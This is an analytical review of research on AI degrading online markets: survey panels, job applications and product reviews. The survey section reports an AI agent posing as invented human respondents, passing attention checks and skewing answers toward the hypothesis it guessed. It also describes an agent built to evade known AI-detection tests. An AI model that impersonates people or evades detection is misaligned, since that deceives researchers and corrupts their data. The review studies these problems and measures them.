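Panels and researchers have long used attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass them. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model, took 20 checks 300 times, each time as a new invented person with an age, education, income and home state. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also passed most of the questions that researchers had written specifically to expose AI.

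A completed survey cost about $0.05 to produce. If the survey paid $1.50, the agent's principal would keep about $1.45.

Some of the agent's answers were worse than random noise because they leaned toward the result the experiment was meant to show, which the agent had usually guessed. Westwood gave it an experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike on another country. In an earlier version with human participants, 50% supported the strike if the country was not a democracy and 41% if it was, a gap of 9 percentage points. When the agent answered, support was 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. If one answer in ten came from such an agent, a true gap of 9 points would appear as 11.5, and the researcher would have no obvious reason to be suspicious.

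Westwood did not put the agent on a panel. To save time, most of the trials also skipped filling in a survey page, so the 99.8% describes the agent's answers and not whether a website could detect it from its behaviour. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. The distinction is sound, although one co-author works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is overstated, because Westwood released the code that generates the answers and kept back only the scripts that submit them.

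Westwood does not contend that agents dominate panels, and thinks their number may be impossible to measure exactly. Several groups have since tried.

### How many answers come from AI

The best-known early figure concerns people using AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated from their keystrokes and the summaries that 33–46% had used AI. Chatbots are good at summarising, and the researchers were unsure how far the figure applied to other tasks.

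Surveys of workers also give high numbers, but they usually measure whether someone has ever used AI, which is a poor guide to how much of the data it affects. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured both. They got 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to share their chat histories and records of completed surveys. They looked for chats that took place during a survey and supplied some of its content.

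Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a survey at least once. But it had helped with 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the share did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the donors also used other AI services more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not see those chats. It could also be lower among Prolific workers generally, many of whom use ChatGPT less than the donors do.

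Some of the more alarming figures look weaker on inspection. The preprint *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported evident AI use in up to 45% of submissions in its authors' lab. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, instead reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Pasting suggests AI use, but people also paste text they have written elsewhere.

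Chat histories can identify people who ask AI for help, but not agents that work alone. The best evidence on agents comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests for AI on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught agents without catching many people. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of these, while commercial agents with simple instructions failed every time. They then ran the survey on seven panels.

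| Panel | Respondents | Failed at least one AI test | Answers needed to equal 100 from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 108 |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 114 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 120 |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 122 |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 130 |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% | 147 |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 274 |

The last column applies the formula above. It allows for the 2.4% of people who fail anyway, and assumes that everyone else who failed was an agent and that the researcher kept their answers. This probably overstates the damage, since a person at home who looks things up or pastes text can also fail. The samples are also small. Prolific's 6% is 12 out of 200 participants, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3.5% to 10% and is not statistically distinguishable from the rate for people tested in person.

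*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, objects that outsiders cannot test the tool.

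The flagged responses were also poor, whereas chatbots the team ran through the same survey outscored people on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged responses came from the crude scripts that have plagued surveys for decades. But the results would look the same if the detector caught crude scripts and missed good agents, so it matters how hard good agents are to catch.

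Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. Six of the agents came from designers who did not know the tests, and the tests caught them every time. A seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practise against them, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That is more than 100 times Westwood's figure of $0.05, which covered plausible answers but not evasion of these tests. Using the agent to collect survey payments would lose money, though it would break even in under three years if the cost halved every year. Someone who wanted to shift a poll might pay the $6.23 anyway.

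MTurk does worst in every comparison, though the estimates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and MTurk, and flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 84% of 49 MTurk participants for AI use. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. People can commit this kind of fraud without AI. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes people buying and selling MTurk worker IDs on Facebook, and "bots" that turned out to be people abroad with little English.

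### Catching agents without rejecting people

Survey panels now market their ability to tell human answers from AI ones. Prolific introduced a check for AI-written text in May 2025 and later added one for agents. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that the text check has a precision of 98.7%, meaning that nearly all the answers it flags are AI-written, and a false positive rate of 0.6%.

Precision depends on how common AI answers are. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 answers and AI wrote 1% of them, roughly the rate that Sehgal and colleagues observed. If the check catches all 100 of those, it also flags about 59 of the 9,900 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged answers would be honest. With this false positive rate, the check could reach 98.7% precision only if AI wrote at least about 30% of the answers.

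The agent check did better in its trial, catching all 125 surveys answered by agents and flagging none of the 124 answered by people. But 124 people are too few to rule out false flags. A check that wrongly flags one person in fifty would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them.

Other checks do worse. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests and discarded some because more than 16% of in-person participants failed them. A researcher who used those tests without first trying them on known humans would have thrown out a lot of honest work. Westwood warns that harder puzzles mainly exclude people with less education or weaker English, which would also bias the sample. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that developers designed AI-writing detectors for long texts, whereas survey answers are often fragments.

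So far, though, researchers on Prolific seem to reject too little AI work rather than too much honest work. Sehgal and colleagues found that these researchers approved 99.7% of unassisted submissions and 99.6% of AI-assisted ones. Workers were paid in all 60 cases where they used AI despite instructions that visibly banned it. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which Prolific's text check does not examine.

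Under its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* policy, Prolific credits researchers with double the cost of any submission that turns out to be non-human. This resembles the warranties that Grossman described, but Grossman's lawyer earned less whenever the client lost, which everyone could see. Prolific pays only when its own agent check flags a submission, so it pays nothing for an agent that the check misses.

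A clean panel should be able to charge more. By the figures in the table, 274 answers from MTurk were worth about as much as 108 from Prolific, so a buyer who could not remove bad answers should have been willing to pay two and a half times as much per answer on Prolific. Good tests narrow the gap, since a buyer who discarded every MTurk respondent who failed one would need about 170 answers to keep 100. Zhang and colleagues compared the panels' quality but not their prices, so the data cannot show whether clean panels earn such a premium, but they expect that keeping agents out may make online data more expensive.

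### Who has left

Some buyers left the worst panel, MTurk, but they began leaving before AI could answer surveys. Xu and Malkin note that many academics moved from MTurk to Prolific because of worries about data quality that arose years before chatbots. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023), published less than four months after ChatGPT's release, found better data on Prolific and CloudResearch than on MTurk.

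Westwood recommends going further, to face-to-face interviews or samples drawn from postal addresses, where running an agent would be impractical. Gordon calls returning to only in-person interviews "extremely regressive", because online samples are usually more diverse. Neither gives figures on how many survey buyers have switched to these methods.

MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026 and closed permanently on September 30. Amazon gives no reason in its notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), so the closure does not establish that the market unravelled. Bad data may have driven buyers away. But firms that once paid people to label pictures or sort text can also have AI do it openly, which would have reduced their need for MTurk even if every worker there had been honest.

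There is even less evidence on whether honest workers are leaving Prolific. If they were leaving and AI users were staying, the share of assisted submissions should have risen, but it did not rise over three years. However, Sehgal and colleagues could study only workers who were still around to donate their records, which excludes anyone who had already quit. Prolific could check its own logs to see whether workers who pass its authenticity checks leave sooner than those who don't.

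Honest workers may also stay when Akerlof's model predicts that they will leave. The owner of a good car can keep driving it instead of selling, but some survey workers have no better alternative. Kauffman began working full-time on MTurk in 2015 after an illness made it necessary to work from home, and describes having "no meaningful choice" about the low pay. If many workers are in that position, falling pay and a growing number of agents could make them poorer without making them leave. Buyers would then leave first, because they can take their surveys to another panel.

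## Job applications from people, AI tools and invented candidates

Many employers don't much care whether a person or an AI wrote a cover letter if the applicant can do the job, whereas survey researchers need answers from people. Surveys of employers often include questions about "fake" or "AI-generated" applicants. These terms can mean a real applicant who uses AI to write, software that applies for jobs in bulk, or a candidate who is invented or posing as someone else.

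An applicant who uses AI is a real person who will turn up for work. They are a lemon only if AI makes them look better than they are. That hurts both the employer and applicants who write well without help.

Bulk-application software is an AI agent acting for a real job seeker, who may be a good candidate. Its applications are still worth less than they appear, because they suggest an interest in the job that the person may not have. In an interview for *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025), Paddy Lambros, who runs the AI careers company Dex, described people who sent out thousands of applications a day and came to interviews unsure what the company did. Such applications waste the employer's time and take attention away from other applicants.

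An invented candidate can be a lemon even if the work is good, because the employer gives pay and access to someone it cannot hold responsible.

### Two experiments with cover letters

The best evidence on AI-assisted applicants is in *Labor market signals*, which the Journal of Labor Economics accepted in February 2026. The first of its two experiments, in spring 2024, involved 137 job-seeking students who were about to graduate from two Dutch universities. Each had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group got a ten-minute lesson in prompting and the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The others had no AI. Two recruiters from the firm graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

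ChatGPT raised the letters' average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, which is significant only at the 10% level. The gain was larger, about 0.32, for letters near the bottom of the range, so the weaker letters moved closer to the stronger ones. Most of the improvement was in the openings and closings. Recruiters deciding whom to interview cared most about the paragraph on motivation and about clarity, and ChatGPT did not measurably improve either. It cut language errors by almost 40%, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

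The experiment did not detect that ChatGPT made students more likely to get an interview, but with only 137 participants it could have missed a large effect. Recruiters rated 28% of the applicants without AI as likely to be invited, and the estimates are consistent with a figure anywhere from about 14% to 48% for those with ChatGPT. The students used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and its successors may be better at writing about motivation.

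In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five letters from a set of 12, half of them written with ChatGPT. One group did not know that AI had been used, another knew that some letters involved ChatGPT and had to guess which, and a third knew which ones did. The recruiters who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Recruiters who knew for certain how the letters were written graded the best ones written without AI 0.25 standard deviations higher than recruiters who were guessing. The odds that they would rate the applicant as likely to get an interview were more than twice as high. About two thirds of that difference arose because the guessers were harsher than recruiters who had heard nothing about AI. Recruiters who knew the origin were only slightly more generous than those who had heard nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant.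 Suspicion seems to have lowered the grades of good human writers, and certainty seems to have restored them. Akerlof's buyers similarly undervalue a good car when they can't tell it from a bad one. However, the set contained only two top-rated human letters, so the result may be partly due to those particular letters.

In the same paper's model, the resulting loss from worse matches between workers and firms is up to 0.8%, close to the 1% fall in surplus that Galdin and Silbert simulated for Freelancer.com.

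An application's score also depends on who or what reads it. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, a field study of recruitment, found that human screeners gave essays written with AI lower scores than an algorithm did, although the official criteria didn't require this. When ChatGPT graded the Dutch students' letters, it gave higher marks to the ones it had helped write.

Some employers no longer rely on cover letters. One hiring manager told LeadDev, a publication for software managers, that most letters now have the same wording and structure, and that he rarely looks at one unless the CV already stands out.

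### More applications for every job

*Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analysed 109 million applications that passed through the hiring software company Ashby. Recruiters handled about 291 applications per hire in early 2026, compared with roughly 100 to 120 in early 2021. The average recruiter made 7.3 hires in the first quarter of 2026, and so handled more than 2,100 applications. Spending three minutes on each would take over 100 hours, or about a fifth of the recruiter's working time. In 2021, 7–8% of applications led to an interview, compared with 4.7% for business jobs and 3.6% for technical jobs now.

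A simple example shows why applicants respond by sending more. Suppose 100 equally good people want 10 jobs and each sends 10 applications, which makes 100 applications per hire. Someone who sends 30 while the others send 10 almost triples their chance of getting a job. If everyone sends 30, each person's chance is back to one in ten, but employers have 300 applications to read per hire. With AI, the extra 20 applications take almost no effort. Nearly half of the US job seekers in a 2025 survey by Greenhouse, another hiring software company, said they were applying for more jobs than the year before, and Paoli reports that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls this an "AI doom loop".

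AI is only part of the explanation, though. Employers were desperate to hire in 2021, so using that year as the baseline makes the later increase look unusually large. Applications were also already rising in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Nor is the loop currently speeding up. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), which covers 161.8 million US applications, shows applications per hire falling from 249 in January 2026 to 199 in August, because hiring rose while applications stayed flat.

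All of this is congestion. If open applications were also filling up with lemons, we would expect employers to turn to referrals and to candidates they had found themselves. But in Perry's data, open applications produced 52% of hires in early 2026, up from 38% in early 2021, while referrals and candidates whom recruiters had approached each fell to about 17%. This is fairly good evidence that the open channel has not unravelled, at least among Ashby's customers, but it doesn't show whether the best applicants have stopped using it.

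Perry also reports that people who reach an interview are now more likely to get an offer than in 2021, and takes this as a sign of better fit. But in the same data, employers interview 36% more people per business hire and 52% more per technical hire. Both can be true only if candidates now turn down many more offers, so the higher offer rate is weak evidence that the pool has improved.

### Jobs that may not exist

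Applicants also face a lemons problem, because they cannot see whether an employer intends to hire anyone. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) cites internal Greenhouse data in which 18–22% of postings in a typical quarter were "ghost jobs" that the company was not actively trying to fill. Some companies post them to collect future applicants or to appear to be growing, while others had a real vacancy until the budget changed. If a fifth of postings are ghost jobs, an applicant has to send 25 applications, on average, to reach 20 real openings.

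The consultancy Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,918 candidates in early 2025. Only half trusted that the jobs they were applying for were legitimate, and 26% trusted AI to evaluate them fairly. In the survey Axios cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. Applicants have little reason to put much effort into a letter if they expect software to reject it unread and think the job may not exist.

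Employers can add to the waste by using AI to write job postings. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes a study in which AI increased the number of postings and made them less informative. The resulting loss to job seekers was six times as large as the time employers saved.

Axios cites a survey in which 38% of US applicants said they had walked away from a job because it involved an AI interview. This is the closest thing in hiring to the exit Akerlof predicted, but the survey does not show whether the people who left were better than those who stayed. They may also have misjudged AI interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants in which interviews led by AI produced 12% more job offers than those led by human recruiters. Humans made the hiring decisions in both cases.

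### How common are invented candidates?

In a Gartner survey from late 2024, 39% of 3,290 candidates said they had used AI while applying for jobs, mostly for their CV or cover letter. In another Gartner survey, from spring 2025, 6% of 3,000 candidates admitted to interview fraud, meaning that they had posed as someone else or had someone pose as them. The 6% doesn't include invented candidates.

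Surveys of employers give higher figures. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 65% of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, which ranged from reading out AI-written answers to appearing as a deepfake. But a manager who has seen one case counts the same as a manager who sees one every day. If one applicant in 200 used AI deceptively and managers always noticed, 63% of managers who had dealt with 200 applicants would have caught at least one.

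Greenhouse's late-2026 survey covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026), they were struggling to tell real applicants from fake or AI-generated ones. This is evidence that employers are uncertain, but their estimates of how many applicants are fake would be unreliable because they have trouble identifying them.

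The most widely quoted number is a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028. The announcement gives no method for the forecast. The forecast also counts profiles, which are easy to create. In a market with 1,000 real applicants, one operator could make a quarter of the profiles fake by inventing 334.

For remote IT jobs in the US, the share may already be higher. Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, reports estimates from Endorsed, a startup that sells applicant screening and flagged 47% of applications in the latest quarter, up from 11% in the third quarter of 2024. The flags are warning signs that somebody still has to check, and Gerut gives no error rate. The flagged applicants often claim to live in Texas and to have worked at Amazon or Google. Endorsed's chief executive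 says that fraudsters choose these details because many real applicants share them, and that the risk lies in a wider pattern of inconsistencies.

Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). That total roughly doubled in a year, but we cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many people applied.

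### North Korean remote workers

The best documented false candidates are North Koreans who take remote jobs under other people's names to earn money for their government. US courts have sentenced several Americans who helped them, so the evidence for them is much firmer than any survey's.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes a scheme in which workers abroad applied for jobs under the stolen identities of Americans. Employers who hired them sent laptops to US addresses, where helpers kept computers from several companies running in "laptop farms". The workers controlled the laptops from overseas, and their pay went through shell companies. The group used more than 80 stolen identities. Two of the helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were sentenced to nine years and almost eight years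 in prison, respectively.

The table adds two smaller cases that the Justice Department announced in May 2026.

| Helpers | Employers deceived | Income from the jobs | Employers' other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, 2021–2024 | More than 100 | Over $5 million | At least $3 million |
| Erick Prince, 2020–2024 | More than 64 | Over $943,000 | Over $1 million |
| Matthew Knoot, 2022–2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | Over $500,000 |

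The last column covers expenses such as legal fees and checking and repairing computer systems. In Knoot's case, these came to about twice the wages, so employers lost heavily even if the work was worth what they paid for it. In the Wang case, someone overseas also accessed a defence contractor's files, including export-controlled technical data.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used its AI model, Claude, to invent careers, write applications and prepare for interviews. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. They seemed unable to write code or a professional email without Claude, yet their work may well have been good enough. Anthropic says it satisfied their employers, but the evidence is indirect because Anthropic could see what the workers asked Claude but not what the employers thought.

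In contrast, a joint alert by several governments, which the FBI published in July 2026, says that North Korean IT workers are often highly skilled. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Anthropic sees only the people who rely on its model. But if AI can now replace years of training, North Korea can send out many more workers.

AI did not create these schemes, as Prince's began in 2020. The US Treasury estimates that they earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. US agencies say one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year, which implies at least about 2,700 workers. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress has found the workers moving beyond IT and applying for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing.

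### Who pays for meeting in person

Many employers have responded by increasing direct contact with candidates. Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis*, which announced its 2025 survey, reported that 39% of US hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine. By the late-2026 survey, more than half of employers had added an interview with a human.

An in-person interview is a signal in Spence's sense. A real candidate only has to travel and perhaps take a day off work, while a worker in another country who is using a stolen name would have to send a stand-in. The interview also reassures candidates, because an employer who spends an afternoon meeting people probably has a job to fill. This may be why 62% of candidates told Gartner they were more likely to apply for a job that required in-person interviews.

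Having to travel to prove their identity is harder on some applicants than on others. Candidates who live far away, care for a relative or can't take time off may drop out, and remote jobs are particularly likely to attract them. If the employer doesn't cover travel, honest applicants must pay to prove who they are.

Perry argues that recruiting teams have taken on the extra work of hiring, because a successful candidate still spends about as long in interviews as in 2021, around 3.5 hours for a technical job. This argument leaves out unsuccessful candidates. Total interview time per technical hire rose from 18 hours to 23.3, so if both figures count time in the same way, the time spent interviewing unsuccessful candidates rose from about 14.5 hours to almost 20.

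Identity checks cost less, but they work badly against stolen identities, because the documents may describe a real person with a real history. A credential proving that a person holds the account would have the same weakness if that person lent or sold it. Employers could protect themselves better by handing over the laptop in person, since laptop farms rely on deliveries to an address the employer never visits.

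Checking references and past employment matters more than it used to. Qian and Yu's proposal to rely on applicants' records instead of their letters depends on the records being true, and according to DiMolfetta, applicants are using AI to make false work histories harder to spot. Referrals avoid this problem because an employee vouches for the candidate, but they shut out people who don't know anyone at the company.

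Most of these checks come too late to help with congestion. In Greenhouse's US data, only 75 of every 1,000 applications reach the screening stage, and 32 reach a first interview. An extra round after that can stop an employer from hiring someone who doesn't exist, but it doesn't help a good applicant among the 968 who never got an interview.

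## Product reviews written by AI

Reviews help shoppers tell which products are good before they pay, which Akerlof's buyers could not do. They serve the same purpose as brand names, one of the remedies Akerlof lists, and matter most to small sellers that have no brand. Employers on Freelancer.com rely on past reviews for the same reason. False reviews harm the market for the product by once again hiding the difference between good and bad products.

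Bought ratings lower the price that honest sellers get, just as hidden agents lowered the price that human freelancers got on the job board. If good headphones are worth $30 to a shopper and bad ones $10, and a tenth of the five-star pairs are bad ones with bought ratings, a good pair sells for $28 instead of $30.

### How sellers bought five stars

Sellers were buying reviews in bulk years before ChatGPT. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. In 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a commission averaging $6.24. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon labelled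 the review a "Verified Purchase".

He and colleagues followed about 1,500 of these products. Few were new or badly rated. When the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them, half had been on sale for at least five months, and their average rating was 4.4 stars. Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Ratings rose by about 0.11 stars, but fell back within two to four weeks.

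Many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, which could explain some of the extra sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. The sellers of 74 products started recruiting around then and got almost no increase in reviews. The other products ended up with a sales rank about 31% lower than those 74, where 1 is the best-selling product.

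When sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. The newest products did worst. Among those listed for less than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after recruiting ended. This counts against some theorists' argument that good new sellers might buy reviews to get started, much as they buy advertising, without harming shoppers.

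Costs help explain why buying fake reviews suits worse products. He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25, a worse one that costs $15 to make and a better one that costs $20. For each fake review, the seller bears the cost of making the product plus about $4.40 in tax and fees, which comes to $19.40 for the worse product and $24.40 for the better one. After Amazon's 8% commission, each additional genuine sale earns $8 on the worse product and $3 on the better one. The seller of the worse product breaks even if a fake review brings in 2.4 extra sales, while the seller of the better one needs 8.1. A bought review is therefore the reverse of one of Spence's signals, because the better seller finds it harder to afford.

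### What fake reviews cost shoppers

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) measured the harm in an experiment with 10,000 people in the UK. Each person browsed a site resembling Amazon and chose one of five equally priced products of the same type (headphones, dash cams or vacuum cleaners), with a chance of getting it for free. The study's funder, the consumer group Which?, had classed one of the five as a "Best Buy" and another as a "Don't Buy".

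With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose the Don't Buy product. Inflated star ratings raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more. Akesson and colleagues estimate the total loss at 12 cents per dollar spent, including 7 cents from the written reviews.

Another group saw sloppy fakes, in which the reviewer admitted taking payment or described the wrong product. These changed people's choices about as much as the better-written fakes did. If shoppers fall for reviews like that, more convincing writing from AI may not add much to the harm each review does, and the bigger danger is that AI makes reviews cheap to produce in large numbers.

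A warning at the top of the search page, with tips on spotting fakes, reduced the loss by 44%. People who already distrusted reviews lost 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who trusted them. Frequent online shoppers were hurt more than occasional ones, so experience doesn't seem to help.

### What AI makes cheaper

AI saves little of the $19.40 that a fake review costs on Amazon. Most of that is the cost of the product, and most sellers paid no commission, so the writing was already close to free. Somebody still has to buy the product, and sellers wanted recruits whose accounts had a history of reviews. On sites that don't require proof of purchase, though, nearly all the work is writing the text and opening accounts, and AI does the writing for almost nothing. AI should therefore make the most difference to unverified reviews.

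*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) uses 13.8 million reviews from the review site Trustpilot from 2023 and 2024, 40% of them unverified. It compares the week before and the week after ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. Verified reviews hardly changed. Relative to those, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars, and the share with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, about one review in 300. The effect came mainly from model releases rather than price cuts.

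Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors. This is consistent with the low cost of an unverified attack on Trustpilot, which requires no purchase. On Amazon, a fake one-star review with a purchase badge requires paying full price for a rival's product, which is why He and colleagues expected to see few of them.

But real customers with a grievance could also have used a new model to help them complain, and the ratings would look the same. In the main analysis, the length of reviews and the similarity of their wording did not change significantly, although short bursts of reviews became more common after new models came out. The figures also don't measure what share of Trustpilot's reviews AI writes. They cover only the change just after each event, among reviews that got past the site's filters, and Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake.

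### Detecting AI in 30 words

People can't reliably spot AI-written reviews by reading them. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) mixed 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products with 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model, which they had told to keep a casual tone, vary the length and make some spelling mistakes. The 288 UK adults who judged them were right 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fakes. Fakes with low ratings fooled them more often than fakes with high ones, which would help anyone trying to damage a competitor.

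Seven AI models did no better, with scores between 36% and 50%. The o1 model accepted nearly all the fakes it had written itself.

Models have since become much better at detecting AI-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested 72 models in *Frontier models need only one text* on whether a person or an AI wrote a text. GPT-4o, one of the seven models that Meng and colleagues used, averaged 55%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. That matches the commercial detector Pangram, whose maker employs one of the study's authors.

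However, those texts average 751 words, and they are mostly essays, articles, stories and academic writing. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, and the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested commercial detectors on reviews, among other texts. Only Pangram could keep false flags to 0.5% without losing accuracy. But according to Chicago Booth, the reviews in that study were 80–130 words long, and detectors tend to be less accurate on shorter passages, so a typical review may not contain enough text to judge.

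Platforms can judge a review by more than its text. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon also looks at sign-in activity, review history and connections between accounts. This evidence remains useful however well the review is written, but it can take time to accumulate. In the data from He and colleagues, Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products that had recruited reviewers. Deletion took more than 100 days on average, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less.

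### Real buyers and invented ones

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a review, not whether the review is honest. It would flag an honest review from someone who likes their new vacuum cleaner and asked ChatGPT to write three sentences about it, but miss a misleading one that someone wrote without AI in return for a refund.

The best available count for Amazon combines these cases. For *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Pangram ran its detector on 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling products and flagged 909, or 3%. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human reviews, up to 150 of the 909 could be mistakes, so most probably did come from AI. However, best-sellers' front pages are not typical of Amazon as a whole, and sellers of obscure products may have more reason to cheat.

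According to TechRadar, 93% of the suspected AI reviews had the verified purchase badge, but this is weak evidence that they came from real customers, because reviews that sellers bought through Facebook had it too. On the products with bought reviews, 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted were verified, compared with 96% of those it left up. TechRadar also reports that 74% of the AI reviews gave five stars, compared with 56% of the others. This may be because satisfied customers are more willing to let AI write for them, since angry customers usually have plenty to say, or because sellers are paying for the praise. The badges and ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

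It is more certain that AI wrote some reviews of malicious apps. DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising for fraud, found apps that secretly played audio on people's devices so that their makers could charge advertisers for fake listens. It also found that some of the makers used ChatGPT to write five-star reviews (Fortune, 2024).

Evidence on whether AI-written reviews are becoming more common is weak. *AI Content in Amazon Reviews*, by the detector company Originality.ai, reports an increase of about 400% since ChatGPT's release, but it gives two different sample sizes, "almost 2,000" and 26,000 reviews. If the share of AI-written reviews started at well under 1%, it would also still be small after a fivefold rise.

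### Do shoppers still believe ratings?

If fake reviews had destroyed trust, ratings would no longer affect what people buy. A survey can show a loss of trust only if it repeats the same question over several years, and most industry surveys are run only once. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), for example, reported that shoppers look for verified purchases and detailed feedback, citing a study by the marketing company Omnisend. This suggests that shoppers are wary, but it doesn't show whether they have become warier.

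*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) combined Amazon sales data with an experiment that rewarded shoppers for accurate answers about fake reviews. The shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were, but were bad at telling which products' sellers had bought them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, they were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a poor sign of fake reviews, and gave little weight to the number of reviews, which is a good one. Reading the reviews did not make them more accurate.

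The text of a review apparently didn't help people spot fakes even when humans wrote them, so there was less useful information for AI to degrade than on Freelancer.com, where the text of a proposal helped employers choose before ChatGPT.

Gandhi and colleagues model a shopper who takes the possibility of fakes into account. Quality *q* and the rating *R* both run from 0 to 1, and the two are equal for an honest product. If *F* means that the seller bought reviews, the shopper expects a quality of:

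E(*q* | *R*) = [1 − P(*F* | *R*)] × *R* + P(*F* | *R*) × E(*q* | *R*, *F*)

Suppose a shopper sees a product rated 0.9 and thinks there is a 20% chance that the seller cheated. If the shopper would expect a true quality of 0.5 from a cheating seller, the product's expected quality is 0.82. An honest seller's product is then undervalued by 0.08 because other sellers cheat, and a cheating seller's product is still overvalued by 0.32.

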